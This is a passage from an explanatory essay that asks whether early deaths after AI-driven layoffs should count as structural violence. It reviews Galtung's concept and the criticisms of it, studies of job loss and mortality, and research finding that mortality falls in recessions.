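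According to *Structural violence and the uncertainty of viral undetectability*, a Canadian study of people living with HIV, Farmer also listed unemployment, along with racism and poverty, among the "hard surfaces of life" that limit people's ability to meet their basic needs.

The literary scholar Rob Nixon saw delay as the main problem. *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2011) uses "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the effects of the 67 nuclear weapons the United States tested in the Marshall Islands in the 1940s and 1950s. Babies there were still being born with fatal deformities in the 1980s. Nixon argued that the casualties of slow violence usually go uncounted, which makes it harder to pass laws that would prevent more, and that politicians treat such harms as critical but never urgent.

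Unlike structural violence, slow violence can have an obvious perpetrator. In the Social Text interview *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon gave the example of people who dump toxic electronic waste and can disclaim responsibility for the deaths because their actions do not look like violence. Deaths from job displacement usually both come late and have no attacker.

### Measuring avoidable deaths

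In 1971, Galtung and the sociologist Tord Høivik looked for a way to compare slow, anonymous killing with quick killing by an identifiable attacker. They chose years of life lost as the common unit, because most people feel that a child's death is a greater loss than an adult's. They measured losses against a "potential world", meaning what a society could achieve with its present medical, organisational and financial resources, rather than an ideal world. If those resources could give everyone an average lifespan of 75 years, and the poorest group lives to 65 on average, each member of that group loses an average of ten years.

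Köhler and Alcock (1976), in *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence*, applied the idea to the whole world. They wanted to know how many people died each year because wealth was unequally distributed between countries. The Context Institute later explained their method using figures for 1979. The first step is to find the life expectancy typical of a country with the world's average income, which was 70 years. The second is to estimate each country's annual deaths by dividing its population (*P*) by its life expectancy (*L*), and then to do the same with the baseline life expectancy (*L\**):

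extra deaths = *P*/*L* − *P*/*L\**

India had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52:

677 million/52 − 677 million/70 ≈ 13.0 million − 9.7 million = 3.3 million extra deaths a year.

The total across all countries was 14 million extra deaths in 1965, or 23% of all deaths that year, and 11 million in 1979. China accounted for three-quarters of the improvement, as its life expectancy rose from 50 to 64.

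Høivik (1977), in *The Demography of Structural Violence*, got a higher figure, 18 million deaths for 1970, using a potential life expectancy of 72 years and an actual one of 53. Høivik also showed that in a stationary population, one whose size and age structure stay constant, the share of deaths due to structural violence equals the share of life-years lost. The formula above gives the same result:

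(*P*/*L* − *P*/*L\**) ÷ (*P*/*L*) = 1 − *L*/*L\** = 1 − 53/72 ≈ 0.26.

By this measure, about a quarter of the world's deaths in 1970 were avoidable. But few real populations are stationary. A fast-growing country has many young people, and so has fewer deaths than the simple formula implies. Høivik therefore also developed methods for changing populations.

The estimates also assume that people in poor countries would live as long as people in average ones if they had the same income. In *Structural Violence at the World Level*, Alcock and Köhler (1979) reported that in poor nations, each 7.7% increase in income per person went with one more year of life expectancy, and they called this connection an "economic law of life". It is a correlation, and better schools or public health could have raised both.

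The choice of baseline can matter even more. Besides 70 years, the Context Institute mentioned baselines of 72, the average for industrial countries, and 76, the highest national figure at the time. The table applies all three baselines to India and to an imaginary country of 100 million people with a life expectancy of 68.

| Baseline | Extra deaths a year, India in 1979 | Extra deaths a year, imaginary country |
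|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 3.3 million | 42,000 |
| 72 years | 3.6 million | 82,000 |
| 76 years | 4.1 million | 155,000 |

Moving from the lowest baseline to the highest adds less than a quarter to India's total but nearly quadruples the other country's. The choice of baseline matters more for countries that are closer to it. This makes the measure harder to apply to AI, because many of the countries with the most office work to automate are rich and already have long life expectancies.

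A better baseline for job displacement would be the same workers under different arrangements, but someone still has to decide which arrangements were possible. In the earlier example of 5,000 excess deaths after AI layoffs, all 5,000 were avoidable if the country could have prevented the layoffs. If the layoffs were bound to happen but better benefits and health care would have saved 3,000 of those people, only those 3,000 deaths were avoidable. If the same AI systems also saved 1,000 lives by improving medical diagnosis, keeping the systems out of the country altogether would have avoided a net 4,000 deaths.

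### Applying the idea to AI job loss

Some writers on AI have come close to applying Galtung's idea to job loss. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) describes the argument of the scholar Dan McQuillan that automation makes people's lives more precarious and incites violence, including the "administrative" violence of handing government decisions to AI. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists job loss and damage to public health, but keeps them separate from violence, which it connects with attacks and armed conflict. Neither work argues that early deaths after AI layoffs are structural violence. The argument below therefore extends Galtung's idea to a case that none of these writers has made:

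1. AI will displace some workers, and governments and companies can foresee that some of them will die earlier as a result.
2. Society could avoid at least some of these deaths at an acceptable cost.
3. The deaths happen because of social arrangements, such as the rules for unemployment benefits and health insurance.
4. An avoidable death matters whether or not somebody attacked the victim.

It follows that a count of the lives AI may cost should include these deaths.

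The first premise depends on how many jobs AI displaces and how much losing a job raises a person's risk of death, both empirical questions. Galtung did not require anyone to foresee the harm, but foresight was central to Engels's accusation. It also matters in practice because governments can only plan for harms they foresee.

The words "at an acceptable cost" make the second premise narrower than Galtung's definition. Galtung counted it as violence whenever a society used its resources for other purposes and people fell short of their potential as a result. Taken literally, his definition would mean that a country that built an opera house instead of a hospital was committing violence. A limit on cost avoids that conclusion, but people will disagree about where to set it.

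Society's ability to prevent deaths after layoffs is also less certain than its ability to prevent HIV infections. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that if AI caused mass unemployment, governments would need policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income. But the stated purpose of these policies is to limit inequality and maintain demand for goods, and they might achieve both without reducing deaths much.

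The second premise also reverses the fifth criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under that criterion, the existence of a remedy is a reason to leave out a slow harm, while for Galtung it is what makes a death violence. OpenAI's approach makes sense for a company deciding which capabilities need special safeguards, since other institutions can deal with remediable harms. It is less useful for deciding what society should count, because an available remedy doesn't prevent deaths unless someone uses it.

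To illustrate the third premise, suppose two accountants with high blood pressure lose their jobs to the same software. One lives in a country where health insurance comes with the job, can no longer afford medication, stops taking it, and dies of a stroke. The other lives in a country with public health care, stays on medication, and survives. The technology and the layoff were the same, so the difference in outcome comes from each country's arrangements for health care.

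None of this depends on Galtung's broader theories. *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, a review of later research, found some support for them, though it was "far from unequivocal". The fourth premise is a moral claim, and most objections to structural violence concern it in some way.

### Is "violence" the right word?

The economist Kenneth Boulding, who had published a critique of Galtung in 1977, complained in *Perspectives on Violence* (1983) that structural violence had begun as a modest concept, covering anything that shortened life, and ended as "almost anything the author did not like". He also thought that intentions mattered, since a tobacco company would be delighted to learn that smoking was harmless, but an assassin would not be pleased to find the victim wearing a bulletproof vest.

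Neither point much weakens an argument that is only about deaths. Boulding accepted that it was reasonable to identify institutions that keep life expectancy below normal and regard them as "at least akin to violence". Boulding also said that people who cause unintended harm are not wholly blameless, and noted wide support for laws that tax or regulate pollution.

Boulding's better objection was that the effects of any large change are very hard to trace. The car changed cities, trade and family life for both better and worse. AI could well be similar, since the technology that puts people out of work may also help discover drugs. That is a good reason to estimate net deaths and give a wide range. But leaving the deaths out amounts to estimating them at zero, and that estimate would need evidence too.

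In the encyclopedia entry *Violence*, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady (1998) argued that people use "violence" for things like beatings and shootings, and that extending it to unfair taxes or housing policies is confusing. Coady also feared that the broad definition would encourage people to think that all social evils have one solution. Better gun control might reduce violence in the United States, for instance, without reducing poverty. And if violence is wrong by definition, nobody can ask whether it is sometimes justified, as when the police shoot a gunman who is killing passers-by.

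Coady was harsher in a 2008 book, calling Galtung's views "either muddled or mischievous", according to *Morality and Political Violence* in Australian Book Review. A philosophical reply, *Structural Violence*, argues that a careful reading of Galtung answers each of the book's criticisms. Galtung did at least distinguish personal from structural violence, and he offered "social injustice" as another name for structural violence.

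Coady is probably right about how people ordinarily use the word "violence", but the four premises for counting deaths from job displacement work equally well with "avoidable deaths" in place of "structural violence". Coady's warning about remedies still applies, because two harms measured on the same scale may need different policies. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, might prevent an engineered pandemic but would not help a laid-off clerk.

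### Who is responsible if nobody is to blame?

A legislator might accept all this and still ask who should act. Galtung was more interested in the consequences of structural violence than in who was guilty of it, so his work offers little guidance to someone drafting a law.

As *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains, the philosopher Maeve McKeown calls a structural injustice "avoidable" if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to do so. McKeown holds that these agents have a moral responsibility to change it, even if they intended no harm. *The Benchmark Trap* applies this to how researchers test AI systems, where most of those involved probably mean well.

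The same reasoning could apply to job displacement. A single employer with cheaper rivals has little power over the outcome. A government has much more, because it sets the rules for benefits and often for health insurance. AI developers are in between, with useful information but little control. The relevant decisions are easier to identify here than in the case of poverty, where Boulding doubted that anyone could identify the particular decisions that would end it. Legislators regularly vote on the length of unemployment benefits and the rules for keeping health insurance after a layoff.

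### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing a stranger into a river seems worse than failing to pull one out, even if the stranger drowns either way. Engels acknowledged that the offence in social murder was "more one of omission than of commission" but insisted that it was still murder. Galtung's definition covers both doing and allowing harm, since it includes whatever widens the gap between people's actual and potential condition and whatever keeps that gap from closing. Someone who thinks the distinction is important could accept that inadequate benefits cause deaths and still consider a deliberate attack worse.

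But the distinction does not separate catastrophes from diffuse harms. If a terrorist uses an AI model to create a virus, the terrorist does the killing. A developer with poor safeguards has made the attack easier and failed to prevent it, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess that kind of risk. An employer who lays someone off is acting, although one could also describe the layoff as withdrawing a wage the employer had no duty to keep paying. Legislators may have good reasons for treating the two cases differently, such as how much control a developer has over each, but they cannot consistently exclude deaths after layoffs just because the developer only allowed them.

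The distinction is also more about people's obligations than about how bad the outcome is. The stranger in the river loses the same number of years of life whether someone pushed them in or walked past.

### A reason to count, but no rate of exchange

Galtung's theory gives a reason to include avoidable deaths in a count of AI's harms, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them against other deaths. Galtung saw no reason to assume that structural violence causes less suffering than personal violence. He was comparing total suffering, which leaves open whether each death should have the same weight.

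Using life-years as a common unit does not settle how to weigh these deaths either. Suppose 5,000 people die after AI-related layoffs, losing an average of 20 years each, while an AI-assisted attack kills 3,000 people who lose 40 years each. The layoffs cause more deaths, but the attack causes a greater loss of life-years, 120,000 against 100,000. Someone who counts in life-years might still give extra weight to the victims of the attack. Coady pointed out that people have a particular fear of those who set out to injure them, distinct from their fear of disease, accident or injustice. A person could accept Galtung's definition in full and still think this fear should make a death from an attack count for more.

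## What losing a job does to a person's risk of death

The argument for counting deaths after AI layoffs depends on the claim that losing a job makes people more likely to die. In *Losing life and livelihood*, Roelfs, Shor and colleagues (2011) pooled 42 studies covering more than 20 million people. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, the death rate was on average 63% higher among the unemployed than among people with jobs. But some of the unemployed people who died early would have done so even if they had kept their jobs.

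### The selection problem

Poor health can cause people to lose their jobs. Suppose a warehouse worker with undiagnosed heart disease starts missing shifts, loses the job and dies a year later. The worker will appear in the statistics as an unemployed person who died, although the disease caused both the job loss and the death. Researchers call this *selection*. People who lose work are already less healthy, on average, than people who keep it, so simply comparing the two groups' death rates overstates the harm of losing a job.

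Adjusting for known illnesses helps, but it doesn't account for habits that have not yet made people ill. Roelfs and colleagues describe two rival explanations. Under the "latent sickness" hypothesis, heavy drinking or smoking first causes people to lose their jobs and later kills them. Under the "coping" hypothesis, people drink or smoke more because they have lost their jobs.

In studies that controlled for such habits, the ratio between the two groups' death rates was 24% lower. That reduction would shrink an excess of 63% to about 24%, since 1.63 × 0.76 ≈ 1.24. But this does not settle which hypothesis is right, because the adjustment removes a bias if the habits came first, but part of the harm researchers are trying to measure if the job loss caused them.

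Researchers can get around the problem by studying plant closures. When a plant shuts, all its workers lose their jobs, healthy or not, and can be compared with similar workers whose plants stayed open. Mass layoffs are almost as useful, although managers can still choose whom to keep. Neither method is perfect, because the healthiest workers may leave a failing firm before the job cuts.

### Deaths after mass layoffs and closures

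The best-known American evidence comes from Pennsylvania. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched men's earnings records to federal death records for 1980 to 2006. They studied men who had worked mainly for one employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 workers. They counted a man as displaced if he left his employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak.

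In the year after job loss, these men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected. The excess faded but was still 10–15% after 20 years. If an excess of that size lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age showed little effect.

Managers might have laid off the least healthy men first, so Sullivan and von Wachter ran a second comparison that included everyone at the shrinking firms, even those who kept their jobs. It gave consistent results. They also left out men who died in the year of the layoff, because the records could not distinguish a man who had lost his job from one who had died while employed. They acknowledged that Pennsylvania's recession was severe, so the average effect elsewhere may be smaller.

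A Danish study is a stricter test because the job losses came from closures. In the working paper *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) followed 33,070 men who lost their jobs when private firms closed between 1986 and 2002. The comparison group was much larger, worked at stable firms and was weighted to match the displaced men on age, education, earnings, industry and past hospital stays. Mortality among the displaced men was 84% higher in the year they lost their jobs, 36% higher over the first four years and 10% higher over 20 years.

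In the version published in 2012, the estimated rise was 79% in the year of displacement and 11% over 20 years. The 11% is an average for the whole period, though *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, cites it as the excess "even 20 years later". The excess in the final years was smaller, about 7% in years 16 to 20 in the working paper.

In the Danish results, the displaced group still had higher cumulative mortality than the comparison group after 20 years. If job loss merely hastened deaths that were about to happen, that group would later have had fewer deaths than the comparison group, and the gap would have closed.

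Results from other Nordic countries are weaker. Closures in Sweden in 1987 and 1988 raised men's mortality by 44% over four years but had no detectable effect after that, according to a summary in *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline* (Hernnäs, 2024). Women's overall mortality did not rise.

Finland is the clearest exception. *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises* describes a study of the Finnish recession of the early 1990s, in which people who had worked at closed or heavily downsized workplaces had lower mortality than those at stable ones. Unemployed Finns were more likely to die than employed ones, but the gap was smaller in 1994, during the crisis, than in 1989, before it. Selection would produce this narrowing, because a large share of the unemployed are in poor health in good times, and many healthy people join them in a deep recession.

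Two other studies suggest that job loss raises the risk of death, but they are less precise. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, studied 3,494 workers at Chinese state firms, where government policy drove the mass layoffs. Job loss raised the death rate by about 50%, and the effect was strongest among people laid off in their thirties. In the United States, Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, found a 23% higher death rate among people who had been laid off once, with a margin of error from zero to 51%. That study included layoffs of every kind, so selection may account for part of the difference.

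An unexpected job loss probably raises men's risk of death for several years. The evidence for a lasting effect is more limited because it comes largely from Pennsylvania and Denmark. For women, even the short-term effect is uncertain.

### From percentages to deaths

A large percentage increase in a small risk is still a small risk. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 workers of a certain age die each year, and that losing a job raises the risk by 50%:

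3 × 0.5 = 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 workers.

In a year, 4.5 of every 1,000 displaced workers would die instead of 3. The difference was about the same in Pennsylvania, where from 1987 to 1993 the displaced men died at a rate of 5.2 per 1,000 a year and the others at 3.7. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

The same percentage increase in the risk of death means many more deaths among older workers than among younger ones, because older workers' risk is higher to begin with. The Danish figures for the first four years after a closure show how large the difference is.

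| Age at closure | Deaths per 1,000 displaced men | Deaths per 1,000 similar men | Relative increase | Extra deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 26% | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 35% | 3.4 |
| 50–60 | 35.5 | 25.3 | 40% | 10.2 |

The relative increase is about one and a half times as large in the oldest group as in the youngest, but the number of extra deaths is about 13 times as large. Counting life-years would narrow the gap, since a man who dies at 35 loses more years than one who dies at 58.

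The first-year increase does not last, so applying it to the rest of a worker's life would overstate the risk. Browning and Heinesen calculated that if 10,000 men like those in their sample lost their jobs through plant closures, 36 more of them would die within four years than if the plants had stayed open. Over 20 years the number would be 111, or about 1 in 90 of the men.

### Norwegian workers in routine occupations

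Closures can show what happens to people who lose their jobs, but most of these closures had little to do with automation. *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk, 2021) comes closest to measuring exposure to automation. It covers 416,003 men and 376,413 women, all Norwegian-born employees aged 33 to 52 in November 2003, and excludes anyone already receiving a disability pension.

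Bratsberg and colleagues ranked each person's 2003 occupation on an index of routine task intensity. The index adds up an occupation's scores for routine manual and routine mental tasks, then subtracts its scores for non-routine manual, analytical and interpersonal tasks. Earlier research had found that employment tends to decline in high-scoring occupations. They then checked who was working or receiving a disability pension in 2018, and who had died by 2019.

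The first of the three comparisons used no controls. The second compared people of the same age, education and family status. The third compared siblings of the same sex, which removes the influence of anything siblings share, such as their parents' income and much of their upbringing. The table shows the difference associated with an occupation being one standard deviation more routine, roughly the gap between an average occupation and one more routine than five-sixths of jobs.

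| Outcome | Men, no controls | Men, with controls | Brothers | Women, no controls | Women, with controls | Sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work in 2018, per 100 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −5.0 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| On a disability pension in 2018, per 100 | +3.3 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +5.3 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Dead by 2019, per 1,000 | +4.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.3 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

After controls, mortality in the more routine occupations was 6.7% higher for men and 5.5% higher for women. The controls cut the raw difference in deaths by nearly half for men and by more than half for women, so much of that difference reflected who held these jobs. Comparing siblings then changed the estimates little, but the estimate for sisters was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

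Bratsberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Frey-Osborne index, which estimates how likely machine learning is to make an occupation's tasks automatable. The results for men were very similar. For women, the differences were small after controls and could have been due to chance. In the main analysis, the differences tended to be larger for people with less education.

Bratsberg and colleagues avoided one form of selection by using each person's occupation in 2003. If they had compared people who later lost their jobs with people who kept them, poor health could have explained both the job losses and the deaths. But the design cannot establish whether automation caused any of the deaths. The index covers the risk of outsourcing as well as automation, and the study did not track individual layoffs or their causes. Siblings can also differ in health or temperament before they choose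 an occupation, and routine work might itself be harmful, for example if it involves night shifts or repetitive strain.

A rough calculation suggests that job loss is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Among men, with controls, the more routine occupations had 2.4 extra deaths per 1,000. If job loss was as deadly as in Denmark, with one extra death for every 90 men displaced, about 216 more men per 1,000 would have had to lose their jobs:

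2.4 × 90 = 216.

Yet only 20 fewer per 1,000 were in work in 2018. Many others may have lost a job and found a new one by then, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap. Worry about losing their jobs may have harmed some of the workers who kept them. The rest of the gap may be due to the work itself or to differences between the workers.

Hernnäs addresses one of these doubts with a study that followed 875,101 Swedish workers aged 25 to 36 in 1985 and compared those whose occupations later shrank with the rest. Its controls included each occupation's death rate in earlier decades, which should capture much of the danger of the work itself.

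Hernnäs used employment trends in the United States to identify declining occupations, because Sweden reclassified its own in the 1990s. By 2015, Swedish workers in occupations that shrank by more than a quarter in the United States had a death rate about 6% above the average. A second method, which estimates the effect of a decline in Sweden itself, gave an increase of 20%. The 6% figure is close to the Norwegian result and makes it less likely that hazardous work explains the whole increase.

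Neither study is a forecast of AI's effects. The Norwegian index rates occupations as less exposed to automation if they involve analytical and interpersonal tasks, but current AI systems can draft legal documents, write software and answer customers' questions. Some occupations that looked safe in 2003 may now be among the most exposed.

### How job loss could lead to death

*Income* is the pathway with the most support in the American data. In Pennsylvania, displaced men still earned about 15% less than expected 11 years later. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that lower average earnings could explain 50–75% of the long-term rise in mortality, and less stable earnings another 20–25%. But they based this on the correlation between earnings and mortality, which is vulnerable to selection bias. Hernnäs cites a study of Swedish lottery winners in which sudden wealth did not reduce mortality.

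Losing *health insurance* may contribute to the extra deaths in the United States, where many people get it through their employer, but Sullivan and von Wachter had no data on insurance. Losing it cannot be the whole explanation, because deaths also rose after job loss in Denmark, where public insurance pays for hospital care.

*Stress* fits the timing better. In Denmark, deaths from circulatory disease among displaced men were 139% higher in the year of displacement and 54% higher over four years. Deaths from cancer did not rise significantly. Cancer usually takes years to develop, so a sharp rise in cancer deaths would have suggested that the displaced men were already ill.

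The hospital data are harder to explain by stress. Displaced Danes were barely more likely than others to go to hospital with circulatory disease, and an earlier Danish study, *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (Browning, Dano and Heinesen, 2006), found no increase in hospital stays for stress-related illness. In their later paper, Browning and Heinesen suggest that stress may have made heart attacks and strokes deadlier for men who would have had them anyway. Some of these men would have died before reaching hospital.

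The evidence on *alcohol* is more consistent. *Job loss is bad for your health* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found more alcohol-related hospital stays among both men and women after workplace closures in Sweden. *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (Eliason, 2015) also found excess alcohol-related deaths in both sexes after Swedish closures in the 1990s. Drinking can therefore be a result of job loss as well as a cause of it, which supports the coping hypothesis.

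Suicide rises sharply after job loss but accounts for a minority of the extra deaths, so a policy aimed only at preventing suicide would miss most of them. The Danish suicide rate was about four times as high in the year of displacement, but this was based on only 15 deaths among the displaced men, and there was no significant difference over the long term. Browning and Heinesen projected 36 extra deaths in four years among 10,000 men, including 5 suicides, 5 deaths related to alcohol and 12 from heart attacks or strokes.

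Finding new work may undo some of the harm. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* pools 38 studies that followed people over time, and reports somewhat worse symptoms among the unemployed and improvement after re-employment. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

### What softens the effect

Unemployed people and retirees both lack paid work, yet retirees usually report being satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues tried to explain the difference by reviewing research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of Gulf states with guaranteed public jobs. They identified three conditions that affect how people fare without ordinary employment: choice, substitute activities, and social context, which includes safety nets.

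The evidence on *choice* comes mainly from retirement. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out of work, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to leave. Ill health can itself force people to retire, so selection is a problem here too, although the studies tried to control for it. A German study avoids this problem by following unemployed people as they reached retirement age. Their life satisfaction rose when they were no longer expected to have a job, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed.

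*Substitute activities* can replace some of what work provides besides pay, such as daily structure, status and a sense of purpose. Older adults who volunteer as little as one hour a week show benefits, but volunteering may not cause all of them, since healthier people may be more willing to volunteer. One of the few results about length of life is that participants in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men environmental work during the Great Depression, lived about a year longer.

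*Safety nets* are the most directly relevant to policy. After plant closures, depression increased almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, and more generous unemployment benefits in some American states reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* cites a similar pattern in deaths. Unemployed people had 2.4 times the mortality risk of others in the United States, but 1.4 times in Germany. These figures cover unemployed people in general, so part of the difference may come from who becomes unemployed in each country.

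Safety nets reduce the harm but do not eliminate it, as the Danish deaths show. Chan and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income would be valuable but insufficient, because it replaces wages but not the other benefits of work. That is plausible for wellbeing, which most of their sources measured, but less certain for mortality, because money may matter more for survival than for feeling useful.

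Wellbeing and mortality can move in opposite directions. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment is less distressing when many people nearby are also out of work, perhaps because there is less shame in it. But in Denmark, job loss raised mortality over four years by 58% in areas of high unemployment and by 19% elsewhere. If AI displaced many people in one place at once, they might be less distressed but more likely to die than if they had lost their jobs separately.

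### Do these results apply to office workers?

The Pennsylvania men often worked in steel and other heavy industry, while AI may displace accountants, translators and customer service staff. But Sullivan and von Wachter found no significant difference in long-term effects between manufacturing and other industries. More than a third of the displaced Danes had worked in finance or other services, although the researchers did not report separate death rates for office staff.

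*Effect of trajectory of employment status on all-cause mortality* directly compared white-collar and blue-collar workers in South Korea. Compared with people who kept white-collar jobs, those who lost white-collar jobs had 3.2 times the death rate over eight years, and those who lost blue-collar jobs had 2.2 times the death rate. But the participants were middle-aged or older, and some had probably stopped working because they were ill. The study is a reason to doubt that office workers are protected from the effects of losing a job, but it is not good evidence that losing an office job is deadlier than losing a blue-collar one.

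Office workers may have advantages that laid-off steelworkers lacked. Many have savings, as well as qualifications that other employers value. The smaller differences among better-educated Norwegians are consistent with this. Those advantages could shrink if AI reduced demand for the same skills everywhere. A bookkeeper whose firm closes can usually look for similar work elsewhere, but that will not help if other firms are automating bookkeeping too. Chan and colleagues warn that the permanent loss of whole job categories could make long-term unemployment more common.

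The Pennsylvania and Danish studies included only men, but women hold many of the office jobs that AI could affect. Hernnäs found that women in declining occupations had a markedly higher risk of dying from alcohol, drugs or suicide. However, women's overall mortality did not rise after the Swedish closures, and the Norwegian results for women depended on which index the researchers used. Applying the men's percentages to a mostly female workforce could therefore overstate the number of deaths.

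AI may also reduce employment without many layoffs, if firms hire fewer people. The closure studies can't show what happens to a graduate who never gets a first job, because they only include people who already had jobs.

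## What rising unemployment does to deaths in a whole population

Studies of laid-off workers don't measure how a recession or a factory closure affects everyone else, including children, pensioners and people who keep their jobs. Some of those effects may lengthen lives. To include them, researchers compare death rates across places or years with different levels of unemployment. Some have found more deaths when unemployment rose, and others have found fewer.

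### Brenner's estimate and its critics

In the 1970s, the American sociologist Harvey Brenner claimed that each one-point rise in the unemployment rate increased total mortality by about 2%. The United States had roughly 1.9 million deaths a year at the time, so a one-point rise would have meant about 38,000 more deaths. Brenner also linked economic downturns to alcoholism and admissions to mental hospitals.

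Brenner compared a country's unemployment rate with its death rate, year by year over several decades, and looked for a rise in deaths during or after each rise in unemployment. But many other things change over the decades that such a *time series* covers. American unemployment fell from Depression levels in the 1930s to almost nothing during the Second World War, and antibiotics came into wide use in the 1940s. A researcher using a series that starts in the 1930s could therefore attribute lives saved by penicillin to full employment.

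The analyst also has to decide which years to include, what else to control for and how long unemployment takes to affect deaths. With only a few dozen yearly observations, different choices can give very different answers. Critics found that Brenner's results depended on which countries, periods and measures of health he used, and researchers who corrected what they saw as errors could not reproduce them. Most other time-series studies suggested that deaths fall when unemployment rises. As early as 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas noticed that deaths tended to rise when business was good.

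### Ruhm finds the opposite

In *Are recessions good for your health?* (2000), the economist Christopher Ruhm compared American states with one another instead of following one country over time. Using figures for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1972 to 1991, he tested whether a state's death rate departed from its usual level when its unemployment rate did, after allowing for nationwide changes in each year. A new drug that lowered death rates equally in every state would therefore not distort the comparison.

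Total deaths fell when unemployment rose. According to a summary in Ruhm (2003), each one-point *fall* in unemployment went with 0.5% more deaths overall, 3.0% more deaths in motor vehicle accidents and 0.4% more from cardiovascular disease. Suicide was the important exception, rising by about 1.3% for each one-point rise in unemployment. Economists call this pattern *procyclical mortality*, meaning that death rates rise in booms and fall in recessions. Other researchers have since found it in Canada and several European countries.

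Ruhm's main explanation was that people look after themselves better when they work less, for example by giving up smoking. But Ruhm reported in 2015 that the pattern had weakened in later American data. Migration could also have distorted the results. If people leave a depressed area but statisticians still count them as residents, the area's death rate will seem to fall because any deaths among them are recorded elsewhere.

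### The Great Recession

The recession of 2007–2009 was a large test of Ruhm's finding. For *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (2025), Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues asked more than 300 experts how the recession had affected American mortality. Half predicted an increase and only 27% a decrease.

The study compares 741 *commuting zones*, groups of counties that approximate local labour markets, which the recession hit to very different degrees. Unemployment rose by an average of 6.7 percentage points in the worst-hit quarter of zones and 2.9 points in the least-hit quarter. Florida, Nevada and Michigan were hit hard, while most of Texas and Kansas were hit only lightly. Finkelstein and colleagues tracked each zone's age-adjusted death rate from 2003 to 2016. Before the recession, death rates in the zones it would hit hardest had been rising slightly relative to the others, so a continuing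 trend cannot explain why they then fell.

For each point that unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, a zone's mortality fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points on average, which gives the headline result:

4.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%.

The fall in deaths began immediately and lasted for at least ten years. The estimate for 2010–2016 was slightly larger, at 0.58% per point, but it was much less precise and could plausibly be due to chance alone. If the effect did last ten years, about 1 in 25 people aged 55 gained a year of life.

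About three-quarters of the averted deaths were among people aged 65 and over. That is roughly their usual share of deaths, because mortality fell by similar percentages at all adult ages. The decline varied much more by education, and all of it occurred among people with no more than a high school diploma, who make up about half the population. Cardiovascular disease accounted for nearly half of the averted deaths and motor vehicle accidents for about 7%. Suicides also fell in 2010–2016, by 1.7% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, contrary to Ruhm's earlier result.

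Cancer deaths did not change, which is evidence against the migration explanation. If people had left hard-hit areas but were still counted as residents, deaths from every major cause should have fallen. Finkelstein and colleagues also followed 6.6 million people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and assigned them to the places where they had lived in 2003. This reduced the estimated fall in mortality for 2007–2009 from 0.51% to 0.37% per percentage point of unemployment. Unrecorded migration may therefore have inflated the main estimate somewhat, but it did not create the effect.

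### Cleaner air and other explanations

Better habits among the newly unemployed cannot explain most of the averted deaths, because most were among older people, who had little income to lose when local jobs collapsed. The timing does not fit either, since quitting smoking takes years to have its full effect. Finkelstein and colleagues found no significant change in smoking, drinking or exercise, and no evidence for an earlier theory that nursing homes recruit more and better staff when other jobs are scarce.

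Researchers found that air pollution fell as unemployment rose. Fine particles, known as PM2.5, come from sources such as industry, power stations and traffic, and can damage the heart and blood vessels. Over 2007–2016, PM2.5 fell by an average of 0.18 micrograms per cubic metre for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. At that rate, a rise of 4.6 points would have cut PM2.5 by about 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre, or 8% of the 2006 national average.

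How much of the fall in deaths this explains is uncertain. Finkelstein and colleagues tried three methods:

- Applying earlier research on how day-to-day pollution affects deaths among older people gave a share of 17–35% for 2007–2009.
- Controlling for each county's change in pollution reduced the recession's estimated effect on mortality by about a fifth.
- Using economic slumps in upwind counties to predict local pollution suggested that cleaner air could explain the whole effect. A slump upwind can clean a county's air without costing it any jobs.

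Each method relies on strong assumptions. The first, for example, assumes that a year of exposure is 365 times as harmful as a day. Pollution was probably an important cause, but the lowest estimates attribute about a fifth of the averted deaths to it.

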